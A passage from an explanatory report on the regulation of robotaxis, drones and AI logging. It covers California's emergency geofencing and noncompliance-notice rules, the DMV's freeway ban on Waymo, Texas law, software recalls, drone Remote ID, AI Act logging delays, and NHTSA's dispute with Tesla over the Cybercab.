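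A newer law, Senate Bill 1246, addresses this. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports fines of up to $10,000 for blocking emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and duties to provide local support from 2028. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) gives the same threshold. Thirty minutes is a long time at a fire, and the car near Redwood City might not have blocked responders for that long.

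The bill that went to the governor also required companies to tell local authorities where their vehicles are and what condition they are in during a system-wide failure. A July analysis by the California State Assembly described this notice as immediate and listed emergency dispatchers among the recipients. In a blackout, a list of stopped cars could be more useful to dispatchers than a faster phone line, because they could send help to a blocked fire station first instead of handling complaints in the order they arrived.

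In July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking emergency responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

### A map boundary sent to a whole fleet

Assembly Bill 1777 also lets a dispatcher, police officer or other emergency official send a company an "emergency geofencing message" to keep its driverless vehicles out of an area. The message must specify the area and the initial length of the closure, which the official can extend. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

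Suppose a building catches fire near the corner of Fifth and Howard:

| Time | Event | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | A dispatcher sends the message | None |
| 14:00:20 | The company receives it | None |
| 14:02:10 | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | Two minutes after receipt |
| 14:02:15 | A car three streets away changes its route | None |
| 14:11:00 | A car stuck behind a fire engine gets out of the area | None |

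The company in this example met its only deadline, although one of its cars was near the fire for eleven minutes.

The law allows officials to use any "commonly available communication methods", which could include a phone call or an e-mail. It does not set a message format, require a test of delivery, or require the company to confirm that it received the message or that its cars have left. The two minutes start when the company receives the message, so if an e-mail ends up in a spam folder, the two minutes never start, and the dispatcher may think the street is clear.

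The company also has to turn the message into an area on its map. The law lets an official identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates. "Fifth and Howard" is only a point, so one company might close just the junction while another closes the four surrounding blocks. If fire hoses stretch for two blocks, the first company's cars could still drive over them.

A car travelling at 30 km/h covers one kilometre in two minutes, so one that was well away from the fire when the message arrived could also drive into the area before the company had to act.

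A fire department has to prepare before it can rely on the system. Once an official gives notice that they want to send such messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. If three companies operate in a city, the fire department may have to learn three different procedures.

A better system could be built with existing technology. The dispatcher would draw the area on a map once and send it to every company in the same format. Each company's computer would immediately confirm receipt and report how many of its cars were inside the area, then send another message when the last car had left. The city could test the system each month by closing an empty car park for five minutes.

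There don't seem to be any public reports of officials using the power since it took effect on 1 July 2026. The law does not require companies or officials to publish the messages, so dispatchers may have used it unreported. This makes it hard to tell whether the channel works.

### Does "direct" mean "leave"?

The law requires a company to direct its fleet to leave the area, but it doesn't require that the cars be gone. An earlier draft of the California DMV's regulations was stricter, prohibiting driverless vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. In its Final Statement of Reasons, the DMV agreed and changed the definition to match the law.

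The public descriptions are still stricter than the law. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), any vehicle already inside the zone "must exit", and a violation could lead to a restricted or suspended permit. The same announcement describes a weaker requirement elsewhere, that the company direct its fleet within two minutes. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the company must make the vehicle detour or leave within two minutes.

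If a company promptly directs a car near a fire to leave but the car stays for 40 minutes, the company has probably complied with the statute but not with the DMV's description of it. The two sides could easily argue about this after a serious incident.

A rule that every car must leave within two minutes could be impossible to follow safely, because a car may be stuck between two fire engines or able to leave only by driving through a crowd. A sensible rule would instead require each car to leave as soon as it safely could, and require the company to tell the dispatcher immediately about any car that couldn't. This would still be stricter than the present law.

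The law also enforces its requirements unevenly. The DMV can't renew a company's permit or approve a larger driving area for its cars unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on phone lines, voice links and overrides. The certification doesn't cover the geofencing rules, but those rules apply to driverless lorries, which are exempt from the rules on voice links and overrides.

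### A permit restriction that a company carries out in software

Until April 2026, the California DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit. This made it hard to respond to problems that were serious but did not justify closing a service. When Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead.

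The new regulations let the DMV order that kind of cut. It can also limit the areas, road types, speeds, weather or hours in which a company's cars drive, or require a person to be on board. The company then has to put the restriction into its software, and some restrictions are much easier to check than others:

| Restriction | What the company changes | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
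| No freeways | The roads its cars may use | Look for the cars on freeways |
| No driving after 22:00 | The hours its cars take trips | Look for the cars after 22:00 |
| Half as many cars | The number in service | Compare the company's list of active cars with sightings |
| No heavy rain | The weather in which its cars take trips | Compare trip records with weather records, once the DMV has defined "heavy" |

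On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on California's freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day on Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which police slow all the traffic behind them. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

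The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions and required corrective action after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo responded that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that these were "largely isolated incidents". But a collision with a construction worker at freeway speeds could easily be fatal, and three cars in one closure suggest a shared fault more than coincidence.

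The order came six days after the cars entered the construction zone, but the public did not learn of it until 17 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. The company can still test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel, and its service on other streets continues.

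Waymo voluntarily stopped driving on freeways in other states as well. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company wanted to evaluate its performance. This was the right decision, but a less cautious company could have kept driving on freeways in those states until their regulators acted.

A ban on all freeways is crude, because most stretches have no construction on any given day. But a narrower order, to stay off freeways with active construction zones, would have relied on the cars to recognise those zones, which they had failed to do. A full ban requires only a map that shows which roads are freeways.

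### What would lift the freeway restriction?

A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem. Waymo has to demonstrate that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not published a numerical threshold for "reliably", and as of mid-November it had given no timetable. There seem to be no reports since then that it has lifted the restriction.

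Suppose the DMV wanted good evidence that a car enters a closed construction zone in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. By the formula in the previous section, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. It could collect these with trained drivers on board, but a good driver will take over before the car enters the zone, so the absence of entries would reflect the driver's performance more than the software's. Waymo would have to report every takeover near a construction zone and estimate what the car would have done next. California no longer requires routine reports of precautionary takeovers, so the DMV would have to request this information.

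Waymo could also test in simulation and on closed tracks, where engineers can set up hundreds of closures with different cones, signs and lighting. The car would encounter more closures this way, but the engineers might not think of the arrangement that confuses it next time. The DMV could reduce this problem by choosing some layouts itself and not showing them to Waymo in advance.

The DMV could also lift the restriction in stages, for example by first allowing freeway driving only on one route or only at night, though night might be a poor choice because highway crews often work then.

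### How does Texas compare?

Texas has also tightened its rules. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in the spring one Waymo car tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane and another drove into floodwater. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies now need a licence and a plan for emergencies, and that the state has more power to oversee fleets.

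The law behind these rules, Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025. Previously, a company could run a driverless service in Texas without state approval. Now it needs authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend, revoke or restrict that authorisation if the company's vehicles endanger the public. The company has to certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails.

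California and Texas can now both restrict a service without closing it. California's rules are more specific about how to change a fleet's behaviour in an emergency. Texas's Senate Bill 2807 has no equivalent of California's two-minute deadline, so a firefighter in Houston depends more on the company's own plan. Texas cities can't set their own rules either, because since 2017 state law has allowed only the state to regulate self-driving vehicles.

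### A recall by over-the-air update

A permit restriction keeps a machine away from situations it can't handle, while a recall is supposed to fix the machine. In the United States, a maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix it for free. If the defect is in software, an over-the-air update may fix it without a garage visit.

A recall can change a limit on how a car behaves. In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its experimental self-driving software let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it detected no other traffic nearby. State laws require a full stop. Tesla had included the rolling stop as a feature, and disabled it with an update.

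A quickly installed update may still not solve the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and checks meant to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

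Waymo's construction-zone problem followed a similar course. After the incidents in May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides and then recalled its cars. Potter reports that the company's federal filing in June described its cars entering closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo later resumed freeway service, and in November three of its cars drove into the closure near Burlingame.

Makers have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have repaired. A car repaired for a faulty airbag usually has a working one afterward, but for driving software the figure shows only how many cars have installed the update. Even from a completion rate of 100%, NHTSA could not have learned that Waymo's cars could still enter a construction zone. To find that out, it would need to know how many times the cars encountered construction zones before and after the update, preferably sorted by software version.

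Recalls also suit some limits better than others. If every car has trouble with flooded roads, a recall can give them all a better way to detect water. ABC13 Houston reports that Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles after one entered a flooded road in Texas. But a recall is far too slow to keep those cars off a particular road that flooded ten minutes ago, so a city needs a working map boundary for that.

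### Publishing limits that software can read

Some cities already publish limits for rental scooters in a form that software can read. They use the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), which the Los Angeles Department of Transportation created in 2018 and a non-profit, the Open Mobility Foundation, now maintains. Companies use MDS to send data to cities, including the Los Angeles trip data that Justin Sanchez sued over, and cities can use it to send rules to companies. Version 2.0, released in 2023, added support for delivery robots.

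The city publishes each rule as a file on a server, and the companies' computers check for new ones. For the closure of Mill Street, a simplified rule might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule type | Count |
| Maximum | 0 |
| Vehicle type | Delivery robot |
| Area | Four corner coordinates around Mill Street |
| Days | Monday to Friday |
| Hours | 08:00 to 16:00 |
| Published | 1 September |
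| In force from | 8 September |

A limit of zero robots in an area bans them from it. The city could cap their speed there instead by changing the rule type to "speed" and the maximum to 6 km/h. The coordinates define the area exactly, so nobody at the company has to interpret "near the school". But school holidays can't be specified in the fields for days and hours, so the city would have to publish separate rules for each term.

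The operator's robots would send back their positions and speeds, which the city's software could compare with the rule:

| Robot | Time | Position | Speed (km/h) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 07:59:40 | On Mill Street | 5.6 | Allowed |
| 17 | 08:00:10 | On Mill Street | 5.5 | Violation |
| 212 | 08:40:00 | 4 m outside the area | 5.8 | Unclear |

Robot 17 entered the street lawfully but had not left when the closure began. The operator can avoid this by keeping its robots out of the street from 7:55. The result for robot 212 is unclear because satellite positioning between buildings can easily be off by more than four metres. The city could draw the closed area slightly larger than the street, but that might also bar robots from a parallel pavement.

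This is better than California's emergency message because every company receives the same area in the same format, and the returned data show whether the machines complied. Old rules also remain on file, so an inspector can look up which one applied on a given date.

MDS gives the operator a rule, but the operator still has to send it to the robots and make them follow it. The specification requires at least 20 minutes between publishing a rule and starting to enforce it, so that companies have time to check for changes. That delay is acceptable for a school street but too long for an emergency such as a fire. An emergency version would have to send the rule to companies immediately instead of waiting for their computers to check for it.

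A city also needs the legal power to require all this. It can make MDS a condition of a scooter permit, but it may not be able to do the same for robotaxis if the state issues their permits.

### Why did DJI remove its drone geofences?

For over a decade, DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, used geofences to keep its drones away from airports and other sensitive places. US law did not require this. In January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. Its app now shows restricted areas based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a pilot can dismiss the warning and take off. DJI had made a similar change in parts of Europe a year earlier.

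DJI argued that the person flying a drone is legally responsible for where it goes, and that the FAA has never required makers to build in geofences. DJI's zones did not always match the official ones, and police and firefighters with permission to fly in a restricted area sometimes lost time getting DJI to unlock their drones. Most drones in the United States now also have to broadcast their identity and position through a system called Remote ID, which can help the authorities find a pilot who breaks the rules.

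Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision, saying there was substantial evidence that automatic geofences had contributed to aviation safety, especially among pilots who knew little about airspace rules. The announcement also drew attention because it came four days after a DJI drone hit a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and put it out of service. DJI's geofences were still in place and had not prevented the flight, so the collision is better evidence of the danger of drones near aircraft than of the geofences' value.

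DJI's arguments are good reasons to use official maps and to unlock drones faster for emergency services, but weaker reasons to let everyone else dismiss the warning. Remote ID helps catch a pilot who has broken a rule, while a geofence can keep a careless beginner away from a runway. A compromise would be to keep the geofences around the most dangerous places and automatically give permission to people the FAA has already approved.

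The case also shows the risk of relying on a limit that a maker adopted voluntarily. DJI could make the change with a software update and did not need the FAA's approval. If a city relies on a delivery company's own decision to avoid Mill Street, the company can reverse that decision just as easily.

### The security of control channels

Any channel that lets an authority stop or redirect a fleet could let someone else do it too. An intruder might impersonate a dispatcher, steal an employee's password or tamper with an update. In 2015, two security researchers showed that they could interfere with a Jeep's engine and brakes over the internet. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent many owners the fix on a USB stick.

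California has required makers of driverless cars to meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks since 2018, according to the State Assembly. Emergency geofencing messages, which go from an official to a company, also need protection. If one arrives by ordinary phone or e-mail, the company has two minutes to decide whether it is genuine. It may miss the deadline if it takes time to check, but without a check, anyone who sounds like a dispatcher could close a street.

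Digital signatures could remove most of this conflict, because a computer can check one in a fraction of a second. It takes longer to decide which officials may send messages, give each a key, and cancel the keys of people who leave. Companies and fire departments could do this during the 30 business days the law already allows for setting up the system.

Limiting what a single message can do also helps. A geofencing message could expire after a few hours unless someone renewed it, and closing more than a few blocks could require a second official's approval. The cars' own safety controllers should still apply, so that a command to leave an area can't make a car drive into a pedestrian. A company can install a software update on a few cars first and keep the previous version ready in case it has to switch back.

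A command that only stops cars needs as much protection from intruders as the steering does. Although a stationary car can't run anyone over, stopping can be dangerous too, as an earlier section explained, and an intruder who could stop hundreds of robotaxis at once could block as many streets as the San Francisco blackout did.

Protection must not make the channel useless in a real emergency. A disaster that leads a city to redirect a fleet may also cut off the mobile network that carries the message, so each machine needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. For example, a delivery robot could finish crossing the road, wait on a wide part of the pavement, and stay out of any street whose closure times it had not checked that day.

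## What happens when a rule comes before the means of checking it?

California required robotaxi companies to obey emergency map boundaries before anyone had agreed on a format for sending them. Governments often issue a rule first and work out how to check it later, because the machines are already in use and people want protection now. The missing tool may be software, such as a database that police can search, or something much simpler, such as a second copy of a form.

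### Traffic notices that the company delivers

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them but couldn't give it a ticket. A sergeant explained that officers could cite only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, although they could leave a parking ticket on an empty car (Newsday, 2025).

Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, hands it to a company representative at the scene, or sends it to the company. The company then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV. An officer who thought the driving put someone in clear danger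 can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours.

The DMV therefore depends on the company to report its own violation. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and the California State Assembly found it unclear how police could check that the DMV had received one. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit for failing to forward a notice on time, but only if it learns that the notice exists. If officers issued 40 notices in a month and the company forwarded 37, the DMV wouldn't know that three were missing.

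The deadline is also vague, because it runs from when the company receives the notice. If an officer leaves one in a car on Friday evening and a cleaner finds it on Monday, the DMV's memo doesn't specify which day counts. This could easily happen. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo drove around San Francisco in November with a parking ticket still on its windscreen.

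The law sets no penalty for the traffic violation itself. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the department reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must do, if anything. The company therefore can't know in advance what will happen if its car runs a red light, even though it knows it could lose its permit for late paperwork.

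The DMV can ask for video of the stop, the car's speed, its braking and steering commands, and its distance from anything in its path. That is far more evidence than a traffic court usually has, so a lack of evidence is not the main problem.

After five months, the California DMV doesn't seem to have published how many notices police have issued, although it lists them among the data that companies must report. There is also no public example of a penalty that followed from a notice. It is unclear whether notices influenced the DMV's decision to bar Waymo from freeways in November.

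Parking is different because San Francisco's own staff write the tickets and keep the records. Gazetteer SF obtained those records for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). They show 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. According to Maxwell, the fines since January 2025 come to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket, and one stretch of road near Pier 39 accounts for 577 tickets. An official could take the Pier 39 figure to Waymo and ask it to change where its cars wait. Nobody has published similar figures for red lights or illegal turns, which are much more dangerous.

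The problem of missing copies would be easy to fix. Police could number each notice and email a duplicate to the DMV, which could then spot any notice a company had failed to forward.

### Drone signals without names

Police in the United States can receive information directly from drones, but they have had trouble using it. The FAA's Remote ID rule, published in January 2021, now requires most drones to broadcast an identification number, their position, altitude and speed, and the position of the pilot's controls at least once per second. A drone with an add-on transmitter broadcasts its take-off point instead of the pilot's position. The signals use ordinary radio methods such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so an officer with a suitable phone app can often read them.

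The broadcast leaves out the owner's name, which is in the FAA's registration records. When the rule began to apply to pilots in September 2023, local police couldn't search those records themselves and had to ask the FAA.

Suppose an officer sees a drone over a packed stadium, and an app places the pilot in a car park 300 metres away. The officer can walk there in about four minutes and, if the pilot is still there, won't need a database to identify them. But if the pilot lands the drone and drives off after three minutes, the officer has only the drone's ID number and must wait for someone at the FAA to identify the owner.

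Drone owners weren't ready either. Because add-on transmitters were hard to get, the FAA held off penalising pilots until March 2024.

In June 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had given local police little help in using Remote ID. The FAA was working on an interface that would connect a drone's signal to its registration, but had no plan or timetable for releasing it. The GAO recommended that the FAA plan the release and write guidance for police.

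The GAO also examined the signal's limited range. The FAA's original proposal, in 2019, would have made drones send their data over the internet as well. The final rule dropped this requirement, so the authorities get no data from a flight unless a receiver is in range. If a receiver's range is one kilometre, a drone flying directly over it at 15 m/s is in range for a little over two minutes. The GAO recommended that the FAA work out how to provide live data through a network, which advanced uses such as long-distance deliveries may also need.

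In June 2025, more than four years after the FAA published the Remote ID rule, President Trump ordered the agency to give federal, state and local agencies automatic, real-time access to the personal details linked to Remote ID signals. In December 2025, Congress also allowed trained state and local police to disable threatening drones, which only a few federal agencies could do before. Both changes should help, but agencies still can't pick up a drone's Remote ID signal where there is no receiver.

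### A duty to keep logs that nobody has defined

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify dangerous situations, monitor the system after its sale and notice substantial changes to it. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

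Under the EU's AI Act as adopted, AI that stops a factory robot when a person approaches could count as high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems mostly do not apply to self-driving cars, which it leaves to the EU's vehicle laws.

The Act doesn't specify which events a robot must log, how often, or in what format. Suppose two companies sell software that detects people near a robot arm. Company A records only the times when the arm stopped. Company B records, ten times per second, how confident the software was that a person was present. A worker is hit at 14:05. Investigators can learn from Company A's log only that the arm didn't stop, which they already know. In Company B's log, they can see that the software was 38% confident and needed 50% to stop the arm, which shows them what to fix. Both companies could plausibly argue that they obeyed the Act.

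Technical standards are supposed to settle questions like this. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. But the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was still unfinished as the deadline approached. The European committee responsible for the Act's other standards, which the European Commission had originally requested by April 2025, was also late.

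The EU then postponed the duties. The duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as some AI that manages road traffic, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission cited the late standards as a reason, but large European companies had also lobbied for a pause, so the standards may not fully explain the delay.

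Postponing the Act's logging requirement spares companies from building a logging system and then rebuilding it when the standard comes out. But in the meantime, an AI system can injure someone without the Act requiring any record of why. The Machinery Regulation's narrower logging duties still apply from January 2027. Even when finished, ISO/IEC 24970 may not fully solve the problem, because a standard for every kind of AI is unlikely to specify how often a robot arm should record its distance from a person.

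### A federal demand without a test

In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation told developers of self-driving cars to stop the cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department as saying that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". KFBK News Radio reported that NHTSA, which is part of the department, wanted changes by the end of the month.

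Neither account mentions a test for whether a company had complied, and companies could interpret "interfering" differently. If a robotaxi stops in a lane near a burning building and delays a fire engine by 20 seconds, one company might count this as interference, while another might count only cars that firefighters had to move.

NHTSA also had little data from before July to compare with. After California approved Waymo's commercial service in San Francisco in 2023, the city applied for a rehearing, objecting that the approval didn't require Waymo to report data on the "large number of street interference incidents". The city knew of stops that lasted from minutes to hours, but mostly from emergency calls, which probably captured only a fraction of them. California's new immobilisation reports include whether a car blocked an emergency vehicle, but the first ones from robotaxi services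 were due on 30 September, two months after NHTSA's deadline.

Even with a good test, companies would have needed more time. Suppose NHTSA had required fewer than one obstruction in 2,000 encounters with emergency vehicles, and a company's cars had 50 such encounters a day. By the formula from an earlier section, the company would need about 6,000 encounters without an obstruction to show that it met the limit, which would take four months. In the three weeks available, it could have shown only that the rate was probably below one in 350. A company could submit a plan or install an update by the end of July, but it could not prove by then that the update worked.

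The demand's effect is unclear. NHTSA doesn't seem to have published a list of companies that met the deadline. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles because they didn't always follow police hand signals to stay stopped. So at least one serious problem with emergency workers remained or appeared after the deadline. The July demand may have made Waymo look harder for such problems, but we can't tell from the public evidence.

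Moon reports that California has since set a 30-minute limit, which a dispatcher can check with a clock. The legislature was already considering the bill in July, so NHTSA's demand probably did not prompt it.

### The Cybercab and the meaning of "complies"

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, Tesla added Cybercabs to its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. Within hours, NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 of them, according to *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service* (Roy, 2026). The agency wants to know how Tesla determined that the cars comply with federal safety standards.

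The rule here, self-certification, is much older than Tesla's Cybercab. A maker whose vehicle doesn't comply with the federal standards can apply for an exemption, which limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said earlier in 2026 that the cap wouldn't apply to the Cybercab, but gave no details. NHTSA has said in the past that Tesla had not applied for an exemption. Outside experts therefore suspect that Tesla has self-certified the Cybercab.

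Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Roy that no reasonable interpretation of the standards would let the Cybercab comply. Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, calling Tesla's decision to bypass the exemption process "gobsmacking". Tesla did not respond to Roy's questions, so any legal argument it has is not public. It may have one, because NHTSA accepted in 2020, as an earlier section explained, that a maker could certify a vehicle that the agency's own test equipment couldn't test.

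Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had already tried to certify a vehicle without driving controls. It withdrew the certification after NHTSA investigated, and received an exemption about a year later, in July 2026. This precedent suggests that NHTSA can win such a dispute, but Tesla may not give in as Zoox did. Former NHTSA officials told Roy that the Cybercab dispute could end up in court, where the agency has sometimes lost.

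Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, fears that Tesla could "flood the market" while regulators spend years resolving the question. If Tesla built 500 Cybercabs a week, it would make 26,000 in a year, more than ten times the number an exemption would allow. NHTSA would then have to decide whether to order a very large recall of cars that people had come to rely on. The agency has not announced a result of the audit.

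These standards mainly cover equipment, so the audit can't show whether a compliant Cybercab would drive safely. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who criticised the Cruise report, told Roy that no public information suggests Tesla is close to driving safely in the wide range of conditions a car without controls would face.

### What was missing?

The five rules failed in different ways, and better software would have fixed only some of them:

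| Rule | Missing tool | Other obstacles | Main consequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's notices | A shared record of notices issued | No duty on police to send copies, no set penalty | Nobody can count the notices, and penalties are uncertain |
| Remote ID | A way for police to look up owners, and receivers in more places | Little guidance for police | Many flights go unseen, and some pilots unidentified |
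| AI Act logging | A finished standard | Pressure from companies to delay | Postponement |
| NHTSA's demand on emergency crews | A definition and a measure of interference | Too little time to prove a fix | Companies decide what counts |
| Self-certification of the Cybercab | Tests for cars without controls | No power to require approval before sale | The cars carry passengers during the dispute |

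Remote ID is the clearest case of missing software. The FAA had the owners' names and police could receive the drones' ID numbers, but no system connected the two. Training mattered too, since police with no training in Remote ID would gain little from a better database.

In California, the technology is easy but the legal duties needed for enforcement are missing, so a better recorder in the car would not help. The legislature created notices of noncompliance in 2024 without setting a penalty, and the DMV wrote detailed instructions for companies without arranging to get copies of the notices from police. It is hard to know whether these omissions were oversights or came from a reluctance to punish the companies.

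The Cybercab dispute is mainly about legal power, because NHTSA can't refuse a vehicle before it goes into use. A European approval authority could withhold approval until it had a test it trusted. That would protect the public better if the car were dangerous, but it would keep a safe car off the road until the test was ready.

Political will is the hardest factor to judge from outside. NHTSA could have opened formal defect investigations into blocked fire engines instead of making a general demand, but investigations can take many months, and the agency may have thought a public warning would work faster.

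### The case for leaving the tools open

There is a good argument for making a rule before anyone has the tools to check it. The rule can state the result people want, such as "do not delay an ambulance", and let companies work out how to achieve and demonstrate it, since they understand their machines better than regulators do. If a law had specified in 2015 exactly which signals a self-driving car must record, it might have required a list of detected objects that some newer driving systems never produce. California specified disengagements as a measure early on and later dropped it.

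The Cybercab is probably the best evidence for this view. The dispute over it arose because old standards specified equipment and test methods for cars with drivers. Those detailed rules didn't prevent a private interpretation of the law either, and they made an exemption necessary even for a vehicle that might have been safe.

Rules can also lead people to build tools that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Few drone makers had a reason to broadcast their customers' positions until the FAA required it. Once drones were broadcasting, developers had a reason to write phone apps that could read the signals. The AI Act similarly gave standards committees a strong reason to work on logging.

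In 1970, the US Congress required carmakers to cut major exhaust pollutants by about 90% within a few years, though no carmaker had a system ready for mass production. Carmakers got extra time, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. The technology might have taken much longer to arrive if Congress had waited for it before setting the rule.

But that law left open only how carmakers would cut pollution. The government could measure the result by testing the exhaust with an instrument. NHTSA's demand about emergency crews also left open how to measure the result, so neither a company nor the agency could know when a car was good enough. Authorities can safely let companies decide how to meet a requirement much more often than they can let them decide how to measure compliance.

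The cases also suggest that a rule leads people to build the tools for checking it only if they have a duty or a reason to do so. The Remote ID rule required drone makers to add transmitters, and they did. But it set no deadline for the FAA to give police access to owners' details, and the agency still had no timetable in 2024. The AI Act set a deadline for companies, but the EU postponed it when the standards committees ran late.

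Koopman makes a related argument for California's notices in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), which is that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, so just "keeping score" might motivate it as well as a fine. Waymo's parking record gives this some support. The city counted every ticket and charged about $115 for each, yet the number of tickets kept rising. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so its cars may not have become worse at parking, but the fines clearly didn't stop the violations.

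The freeway ban had a much larger effect, because Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide. According to Rivers, Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, two days before the ban took effect. A score could be useful if it led to restrictions like this one sooner. The DMV would need a complete count to do this, and it would help to announce in advance how many serious violations would trigger a review.

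An outcome-based standard for the Cybercab would also need a new testing tool. NHTSA could require that a car stay under control in a sudden swerve, whether or not it has a steering wheel. To test this, the agency would need a way to make the car swerve on command. Tesla would have to give NHTSA a control interface for the test track, and engineers would have to make sure nobody could use it on a public road.

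## What does outside observation find that a machine's own record does not?

A self-driving car can break a rule and still record a lawful trip. Suppose its software mistakes a stopped school bus for a parked lorry and the car drives past. The log will show a car lawfully passing a lorry. Finding the violation requires evidence that doesn't depend on the car's software, such as video from a camera on the bus.

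### How a violation can go unlogged

Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Software might test for this with the rule "always, if a school bus ahead has its stop arm out, the car does not pass it". Like the German rules on passing, this rule has a premise and a conclusion. When the premise is false, the car can't break the rule, so the software counts the rule as kept.

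A runtime monitor usually gets the premise from the same perception software that drives the car, so one mistake can cause the violation and also hide it:

| Stop arm | What the software recognises | What the car does | Car's log | Camera on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Stop arm out | Waits | No violation | No violation |
| Out | Stop arm out | Passes | Violation | Violation |
| Out | Parked lorry | Passes | No violation | Violation |
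| In | Stop arm out | Passes | Violation | No violation |

The car's own video may still show the bus, but someone has to find the right footage. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's fleet at about two million miles per week. At an average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours. Waymo could search its recordings with better software than the cars carry, though that software might make some of the same mistakes. A complaint that gives a time and place reduces the search to a minute or two of video.

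If the software recognises a school bus and the car drives on anyway, the car's log already contains the evidence. Waymo's failures around school buses seem to have included both this kind and cases where the software did not recognise the bus.

### Cameras on Austin's school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, given what Waymo had told it and how far the fleet drove.

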